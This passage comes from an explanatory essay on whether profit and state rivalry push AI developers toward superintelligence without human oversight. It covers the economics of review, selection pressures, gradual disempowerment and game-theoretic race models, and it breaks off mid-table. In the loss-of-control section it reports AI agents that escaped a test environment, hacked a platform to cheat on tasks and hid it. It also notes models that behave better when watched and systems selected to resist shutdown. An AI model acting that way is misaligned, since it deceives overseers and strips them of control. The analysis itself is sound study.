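# Whether commercial and state incentives push developers toward superintelligence without human oversight

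## What the claim says and what counts as human oversight

Many people who build, study or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) hold that money and rivalry push developers toward superintelligence without human oversight. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The claim can be true even if nobody wants an unsupervised superintelligence. Its supporters argue that companies earn more from stronger and more independent systems, that companies that wait lose customers and investors to competitors, and that governments afraid of falling behind another country will not make developers wait.

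That argument contains four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. More capable AI systems earn more than less capable ones.
2. Unsupervised systems earn more than supervised ones.
3. Competition forces developers to go ahead even when they would rather hold back.
4. States add to the pressure and do not restrain it.

AI capability may well be worth a great deal. Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares, has estimated its potential market at $30 trillion, according to the media scholar Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. That figure is a pitch to investors rather than actual revenue. Even if Anthropic did earn that much, it might do so with staff checking everything its systems produce, much as airlines make money with two pilots in the cockpit. Whether the checking loses money depends on the cost of staff time and the cost of the mistakes staff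 would catch. The answer may differ between a program that sorts photographs and one that runs a power grid.

The claim about competition assumes that developers are somewhat reluctant to press on. If they all want to do so anyway, rivalry may change their speed but doesn't force them. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, believes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. A government could give that assurance by binding both companies, which is why the claim about states matters as much as the other three. In September 2026 the White House did little to provide it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for AI companies as pressing ahead, projecting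 optimism and policing themselves. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the rivalry between superpowers mathematically and concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest.

### The basic terms

A system can be superhuman at one task without being superintelligent. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, made a piece of AI training code run about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet Anthropic found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals were worth pursuing, and a superintelligence would have no such gaps.

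US government documents now use the word more broadly, to mean AI in general. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order takes its definition from an existing AI statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A federal policy on "Super Intelligence" can therefore apply to a program that suggests films.

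Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving its steps. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. In March 2024, the longest software tasks that Anthropic's models could finish alone at least half the time were ones that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, they were ones that take about twelve hours. These figures measure ability, but a company can give a system more or less autonomy than it could handle.

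In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. In the plainest case, each version of Claude would build the next with no human taking part, a prospect that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. People also use the term for partial cases, in which humans still choose the direction of research, and this causes confusion. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the process was starting across the industry, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part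 2* (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent the "full" version.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed it. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control". Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm could take over machines across the whole internet and stay there. Such a takeover would fit the strict definition better, because switching off any one computer would not end it.

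### Three levels of oversight

People can oversee an AI system at three levels. They can approve its individual actions, as when an agent must ask before running a command. They can watch it work and keep the power to stop it. They can also decide what will succeed it, including what developers train the next model to do, how much autonomy they give it and whether they release it.

Anthropic's software development shows how a company could stop having people approve individual actions but keep other forms of human oversight. Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic adopted before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026, and human reviewers could not keep up. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's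 website, all of which engineers had missed. If Anthropic let the reviewer make the final decision, no person would approve individual changes, but staff could still record what the agents did, undo bad changes, shut the agents down and choose which model to train next.

A company that no longer approves every action its AI systems take, but still monitors them and decides what comes next, has not abolished human oversight. Evidence that companies have stopped approving every action is easy to find, but it does not establish that they will stop monitoring their systems or let them decide what comes next. The claim about superintelligence is alarming mainly because of those last two possibilities, so it needs evidence about them.

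There is some reason to think that human oversight is eroding too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, could corrupt the development of its successors if nobody checks it well enough. Oversight also works less well on a system that can tell when people are watching. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals, reports in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that models appear better aligned when they reason about oversight.

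People can formally keep the choice of the next AI model while having less and less real control over it. According to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate most of their research, until people mainly read the results of experiments that AI systems ran and reports that AI systems wrote. A manager would still approve the next model, but would depend on the previous model for nearly everything known about it. Giving up that approval as well would be a handover, in which humans give significant decision-making power to AI systems. Apollo Research calls this "AI Handoff". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports from San Francisco that some of the people who build AI already regard it as one of the better outcomes.

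### Whose oversight

The humans in "human oversight" may be the staff of an AI system's owner, government officials or the public. One of these groups can have full control of the system while the others have none.

Most of the arrangements that companies have accepted so far concern oversight by the owner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Apart from the external audits, these measures have companies supervise themselves, and Karpf asks whether anyone should let the industry do so.

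Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators goes further. These outside assessors would have employee-like access to a developer's training, testing and internal use of models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. His list of their duties does not include stopping anything, so someone else would still have to act on their findings.

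Public oversight requires still more, including the public's consent. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without that consent. This objection would hold even if every safety team did its job perfectly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, similarly called for a ban on developing superintelligence in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

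*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes the danger that AI systems overpower humanity from the danger that whoever controls superintelligence uses it to take over. A company whose engineers could halt their system at any moment would have solved the first problem, but the company might still use the system to seize power. Even if owners keep control of their systems for their own sake, that doesn't show that governments or the public can control the owners.

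### Incentives, motives and behaviour

An incentive is what an actor would gain by doing something, a motive is what the actor wants, and behaviour is what the actor does. When arguing about AI companies, people often use evidence of one to draw conclusions about another.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but earns a six- or seven-figure salary and thinks that quitting would change nothing because another company would build the same thing. The essay concludes that each researcher's incentives push toward a collective disaster. This is a fair account of what the researcher gains by staying, but it doesn't show what researchers actually do, and some leave. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*,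 mentions one who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and quit the industry with a public warning.

Other writers infer incentives from developers' behaviour. *Ethical AI moral judgments swamped by competitive forces*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, describes hurried product releases and the departure of safety staff from OpenAI, and explains them as "all about incentives". That may be right, but people with a sincere conviction could hurry just as much even if it earned them nothing. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

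Public statements also don't settle what a company's leaders want. When the heads of several developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, attributed the call to fear of competition. Martin allowed that the leaders might be sincere but pointed out that their planned share listings rewarded the opposite course. The most informative cases are those in which a developer had to give something up to be cautious, because the company then had to choose between its incentives and its professed motive.

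### From Good's machine to the public argument

The fear that machines will surpass their makers is much older than today's AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's reasoning doesn't involve profit or competition between companies, but he did see a reason to hurry. He wrote, in a line quoted by Roanoke College, that the survival of man depended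 on building the machine early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's passage in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the AI researcher Goertzel, the book gathered arguments that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years, and it briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates, after which Musk set out to build such an AI himself. Goertzel rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism, but his account is an example of a recurring story in this debate, in which a warning about the technology leads someone new to compete in building it. In 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. By September 2026 the discussion had spread to senators, foreign ministries and stock markets. Giella reports that at the start of December Senator Bernie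 Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The public argument of 2026 is as much about why companies that call the machine dangerous keep building it as about Good's question of what a machine could do to itself.

There are five views on whether incentives push developers toward superintelligence without human oversight. Some people argue that less human supervision means more profit. Others emphasize rivalry, which they say forces even cautious developers to hurry, or the appeal of superintelligence to people who want power. Their opponents reply that owners profit from keeping control, or that a belief in the inevitability of superintelligence matters more than any incentive. Much of the disagreement is about three questions: whether removing oversight is profitable, what companies have done when caution was costly, and whether the United States and China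 are racing to build superintelligence.

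## The argument that less human supervision means more profit

The economic argument against human oversight starts from the money and time it takes. A company that pays someone to check an AI system's work has to pay for the checker as well as the system, and wait for both. The checker is worth the wage while the system makes many mistakes, but as the system improves, the checker finds less to correct for the same wage. People who make this argument therefore expect each reduction in supervision to look sensible to the company making the cut.

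### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against a proposal to make powerful AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which calculate and advise while people carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed this a few years earlier, compared such a system to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it. An "agent AI" would work out the best action in the same way and then perform it. Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out that last step and still have an extraordinarily useful system.

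Branwen thinks they would give up a great deal, starting with speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the steps of a process that you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. A competitor without an overseer has no such limit, so trading firms keep few people in the loop. Branwen is not surprised that one of them, Knight Capital, suffered heavy losses, since staff can struggle to understand a fault and intervene in time.

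People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans, who no longer had to be grandmasters, picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. An overseer who seldom has to act also loses the skill to do so, like a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years.

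Branwen's other main argument is that agents learn better than tools. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only when it played against itself and tried positions that had not come up in human games. More generally, a system that can choose its training data, look things up or run experiments will learn more than one that learns only from the data it is given.

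This second argument has less to do with oversight than it may seem. A program that picks its own training examples is an agent in a narrow sense, but engineers can still watch it, stop it and decide what to build next. The chess example is also limited, because a chess program's operator finds out within hours whether it played well, and a blunder only loses a game. Branwen concludes, fairly modestly, that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". As a prediction about products, this has held up well. Developers now try to make their systems act as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives much the same reason as Branwen did, that doing so makes business sense and users want it.

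### Why AI research feels the pressure most

Under Amdahl's law, human review limits the speed of research more as the machines get faster. Suppose a research cycle consists of one hour in which an AI system writes and runs an experiment, followed by one hour of human review. If the machines become ten times faster, the cycle falls from 120 minutes to 66, only a 1.8-fold speedup. If the company also removes the review, the cycle falls to 6 minutes, a 20-fold speedup.

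Dropping the review would have made the company twice as fast before the machines improved, and makes it 11 times as fast afterwards. The gain from dropping the review has grown more than fivefold, even though the reviewer has not changed. This is the best reason to expect the pressure to drop human oversight to grow as AI becomes more capable.

The gain from removing human review should be greatest in AI research. In most industries, other steps also hold up the work. A builder who has to wait a week for concrete to harden gains almost nothing by skipping an hour's inspection. Much AI research consists of writing code and running small experiments, and Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adopts. Once machines do both, human review may be the longest step left. The gains also compound, because faster research produces better AI systems, which shorten the machine's part of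 the next cycle and leave human review as a larger share of the total time.

However, a company has more than two options. It could review one cycle in ten, or one in a hundred:

| Arrangement | Average time per cycle | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Original machines, every cycle reviewed | 120 minutes | 1× |
| Machines ten times faster, every cycle reviewed | 66 minutes | 1.8× |
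| Same machines, one cycle in ten reviewed | 12 minutes | 10× |
| Same machines, one cycle in a hundred reviewed | 6.6 minutes | 18× |
| Same machines, no review | 6 minutes | 20× |

Nearly all of the speed gain comes from no longer reviewing every experiment. A company that stops for an hour of review after every hundred experiments loses only about a tenth of its top speed, though that review will be shallower because it has to cover a hundred experiments instead of one. Supervising the largest decisions slows a company even less. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so a day of human deliberation before training or release adds little delay. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to reduce review of small experiments than to remove people from the choice of the next model.

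### When checking stops paying

A company may also ask whether its reviewers catch enough errors to justify their wages. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, describes a hypothetical case. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years in which they find nothing to correct, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". It then gives the system larger and vaguer tasks. For example, if the system has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company may just ask it for a new campaign. To carry out such plans, the system may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

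A simple calculation shows when the first step pays. Say that reviewing an action costs c. The AI system makes a serious error with probability p, an error causes a loss L, and the reviewer catches a share q of the errors. The company itself bears a share a of the loss, and the rest falls on other people. Review pays for the company when

a × p × q × L > c.

Suppose a company pays $20 for a person to review each action its AI system takes. The system makes an error once in 1,000 actions, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and each error costs $50,000, all of which the company bears. Each review then prevents $40 of losses on average, so the company keeps its reviewers. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 actions, each review prevents only $4 of losses, and the company stops the reviews. This is also reasonable for society, which would otherwise be spending $20 to save $4.

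Now suppose the system still makes one error in 1,000 actions, but the company bears only a quarter of the loss. A review saves the company $10, so the company drops it, even though the review saves $40 in total. The other $30 is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it, so the company has no reason to count it. A company that bore the full loss would keep checking until errors became rarer than 1 in 2,000, whereas one that bore a quarter would stop at 1 in 500, when its system still made errors four times as often.

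Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a more general version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, a firm sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus the expected liability for unchecked errors. The budget rises with the number of AI agents the firm uses and the liability it faces, and falls as the agents become better aligned. If liability is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can on checking.

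Catalini and colleagues also expect the other terms in the calculation to change in ways that make human review less profitable. Having an AI system do a task gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of checking the work depends on scarce experts and on how long the results take to show. When companies automate junior work, fewer people gain the experience that senior reviewers need. Experts who check AI output also produce records of their judgement, which companies can use to train their replacements. In the example, c rises and q falls. A company could have one AI system check another, which is much cheaper, but the researchers warn that similar systems tend to share blind spots. They also see ways to counter these trends, including AI tools that help people check more and simulated practice for junior staff.

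As AI systems improve, the error rate p falls, but companies also trust them with more important work. If errors become ten times rarer but each one does ten times the damage, review is worth the same as before. A company can also check selectively. Suppose the improved system, which makes one error in 10,000 actions, makes 90% of its errors in the riskiest tenth of its actions. Reviewing only those saves an average of $36 per action, well above the $20 cost. So even a company that thinks only of its own profit would probably keep some people checking, though far fewer than before.

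The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows p in advance. The companies Hendrycks describes estimate it from a clean record, which works well enough for small errors. After about 6,000 actions without an error, a company can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. But if an error would cost $1 billion, a $20 review would pay for itself even if the error happened only once in 40 million actions. The company would need about 120 million clean actions to rule out that rate with the same confidence, so months without a correction are almost no evidence about disasters of this size. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not people are watching, which Apollo Research's findings give reason to doubt. A company could therefore drop its checks too early, even if it bore the whole loss, because it mistook a year without problems for proof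 of safety.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that companies will not necessarily check too little when others bear part of the loss. In its economic model, AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diverting more capacity raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. The agents value both their firm's profit and the unauthorised task. When they divert a lot, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. This gives the agents a reason to return to useful work, though the shared risk of disaster weakens the effect.

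The same mechanism can undo part of the benefit of checking. If all firms check more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents drift back to the unauthorised task. More checking alone therefore does not necessarily make people better off, but Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can. The result depends on the agents responding to profit at all, and AI systems estimated the numbers Pinter puts into the model, so it is more useful as a warning against a quick inference than as a forecast.

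### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks also expects companies that refuse to delegate to AI to lose out to those that do, and he expects a similar contest among the AI systems. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. It does not require genes. Companies use different AI systems, build new ones from old ones and copy the ones that do well, so Hendrycks concludes that selection will apply to AI too.

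Hendrycks worries about which traits will spread. If one company tells its system not to break the law and a less responsible one tells its system not to get caught, the second system has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies have a reason to copy it. People will also switch off an easily stopped system more often than one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Over time, more of the surviving systems will be hard to switch off. He calls such traits "selfish" in the way a parasite is selfish, without meaning that the systems intend anything.

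In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks saw so much force in the paper, and asked for a formal model like those that biologists and economists use. Ely and Szentes built such a model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their firms care only about profit and use AI that helps to produce and promote more AI. In the model, machines programmed to distort production in favour of machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. Ely and Szentes find that the transparency of the AI plays a crucial part in whether competition between firms weeds out the wasteful machines.

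Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* (2024) disputes the comparison with nature, pointing out that AI systems do not spread by themselves. People choose them with foresight, and may well choose obedient ones, as dog breeders do. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) responds to a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to a summary by HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that paper warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding AI systems for intelligence would make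 them better at deceiving people.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the owner can observe. A breeder can tell which dogs bite. A company can tell whether an AI system finishes its tasks, but not as easily whether it cuts corners when nobody is looking, and Hendrycks notes that a system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is. Domestication is therefore a good model only for traits that owners can observe. Dropping the checks on single actions also has a hidden drawback, because those checks are one way owners learn which traits they are selecting.

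### From unchecked actions to lost control

The argument so far explains why companies would stop checking most of what their AI systems do, but not why they would give up the power to stop a system or choose its successor. The same reasoning about profit implies that they should keep both powers. A company saves on reviewers' wages whenever it leaves an action unchecked, but it saves almost nothing by removing an off switch, which costs little while unused. The switch also protects against very large losses, including the loss of the company itself, which the owners would bear in full.

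The argument leads to loss of control only if something makes these powers useless even though no company wants to give them up. The switch may become too expensive to use. Suppose a company sees a worrying sign in an AI system's behaviour, thinks there is a 1% chance that it is serious, and would need to take the system offline for two days to find out. If the system earns $100,000 a day, the pause costs $200,000 and is worthwhile if the potential loss exceeds $20 million. If the system runs most of the business and earns $10 million a day, the pause costs $20 million and the potential loss has to exceed $2 billion. The company still has the switch, but it will ignore warnings that it used to act on.

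The people in charge may also no longer know when to intervene. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose AI system repeatedly gives good advice and acts faster than anyone can follow, until the executive's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The chapter distinguishes this from today's "pressured delegation", in which programmers and students use AI because others do, and predicts that people will be no more able to turn such systems off than they can turn off oil companies or the internet. The comparison is apt in one respect. A government could legally close its oil companies tomorrow, but everyone's need for fuel prevents it. Similarly, in Pinter's model, the owner keeps formal authority over the AI agent but cannot reverse what it has already done.

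Hendrycks reasons that if AI systems run the development of new ones, people who have lost control of the systems' actions also lose control of what the next generation will be like. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his paper, describes a more specific route. An AI system may help people develop a successor that is more intelligent but harder for them to understand. The company's managers could refuse it, but they have a commercial reason to accept, because customers pay for a more capable model and few of them can tell whether its developer understands how it works. After several such choices, the managers would still have the authority to approve each new model but would understand less about it each time. In this case the profit motive does affect the choice of successor, which is the power that matters most.

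*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to complete the argument. It begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people's work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, most of it from wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content.

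Kulveit and colleagues then suppose that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that cede control, and may become unable to compete. Employers don't have to pay minimum wages or social security contributions for AI labour, as they do for human staff. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so the replacement comes sooner. As people's work loses its value, they lose influence over the institutions that used to need it. Kulveit and colleagues offer the precedent of the "rentier state", a country whose government is funded by oil revenue and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

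Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and the public cannot be counted on to step in, because trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state instead taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The more profit companies lose to a law requiring human oversight, the more they stand to gain by getting around it, and countries without such a law may grow richer than countries with one.

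This fills much of the gap in the argument, because it explains how people could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up and without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying. The off switch still works, but the company, its customers and the treasury all depend on what the system produces, and the people who might want to use the switch have lost their influence over those who control it. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

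The argument is most convincing about oversight by the public, whose influence rests in part on being needed. It is weaker about oversight by owners, because a few people who own the AI systems could keep complete command of them while everyone else lost all influence, and a decline in wages or taxes would not weaken their control. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this concentration of power as a danger, but argue that much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves, which will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely. That is true of close oversight, but owners could review one experiment in a hundred and spend a week on each new model without losing much speed. The argument also describes mechanisms without estimating how strong they are, so it doesn't show whether companies and states would become dependent before they noticed.

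An owner could still lose control by repeatedly choosing a more capable successor model over one that staff understand. How often owners would do that depends on how much a small lead in capability is worth to them, and it is worth most to a company that fears its competitors will make that choice if it doesn't.

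## The argument that rivalry forces cautious developers to hurry

A developer that thinks superintelligence is dangerous and wants another year of testing may still press on because it expects a competitor to build it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives an informal version of this argument. Building very powerful AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race shortens the time for safety research and draws staff and money away from it. Officials unwilling to fall behind a rival might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

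Unlike the argument about profit, this one works even if unsupervised systems earn no more than supervised ones. It requires only that caution takes time and that developers lose something by arriving late. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a mechanism already familiar to economists. The mathematical models show how much depends on what the competitors want, what they know about each other and how dangerous they think the technology is.

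### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

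A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80% chance of succeeding if it stays ahead. With an enmity of 0.4, the follower values the leader's success at 0.6 and its own at 1, so its expected payoff from staying behind is 0.48. If it cuts its own safety level to just under 0.6, it wins the race and its expected payoff rises to almost 0.6. It therefore overtakes, and the leader has to cut its safety too.

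The cuts end when the leader's safety reaches 0.5. The follower would now have to go below 0.3 to win, and would expect slightly less than 0.3. It expects exactly 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to cut further. In general, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
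|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The teams are equally skilled in all three rows, which differ only in how much the teams mind losing. A company has little reason to race if it would be almost as happy with a competitor's safe superintelligence as with its own. But a government that sees a foreign superintelligence as no better than a catastrophe has a strong reason to race, and in this example the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

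Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger across all the capabilities the teams might have. The result depends on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. At enmity 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

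| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger usually grows with the number of teams, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

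Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions. Two teams that know nothing about their positions have only a modest chance of changing the result by cutting safety a little, so in this example they don't cut it at all. When they know their positions, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Today's developers are closer to knowing their positions than to knowing nothing, because they sell access to their models and publish test results, although they know less about competitors' unreleased models.

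The leader in this model can't offer to slow down if the follower does, because each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others pick. Whether such an offer could work is easier to see in a race between two developers with two choices each.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers can each either be cautious or race. The numbers below show how much each values the outcome, with higher numbers being better. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they were both cautious than if they both raced.

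| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 3 each | Developer 1, rival 4 |
| Developer races | Developer 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If its rival is cautious, a developer gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing instead of 1. Racing is always better by 1, so even a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious should race. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious. To prevent this, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a fine worth more than 1 on any developer that races.

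The next table shows an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The only changes are that mutual caution is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3.

| Assurance game | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 each | Developer 1, rival 3 |
| Developer races | Developer 3, rival 1 | 2 each |

Here a developer wants to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will be cautious with probability p, it expects 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from caution and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so caution is better when p is above 50%. Two developers who both prefer caution can therefore still race because neither trusts the other enough.

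Some developers describe their position as an assurance game, in which each would prefer to pause if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would gain by racing while its competitors paused, so the honest answer would have been no.

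Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get. That remark fits both tables, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual caution to mutual racing and would welcome an agreement that bound everyone. In an assurance game, the agreement may only need to show each developer reliably that the others have slowed down, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to punish those who don't. If the executives mean what they say, the assurance game fits them better, but the only evidence of whether they mean it is how they behaved when caution meant giving something up.

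### How dangerous the technology has to be

A post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when a race changes from one game into the other. Suppose that winning the race with a safe superintelligence is worth 1 to a developer or a state, and that losing to a rival's safe superintelligence costs it 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides lose 9. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and if both try, each has an even chance of winning. The expected payoffs depend on the chance that the winner loses control:

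| Outcome for one side | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
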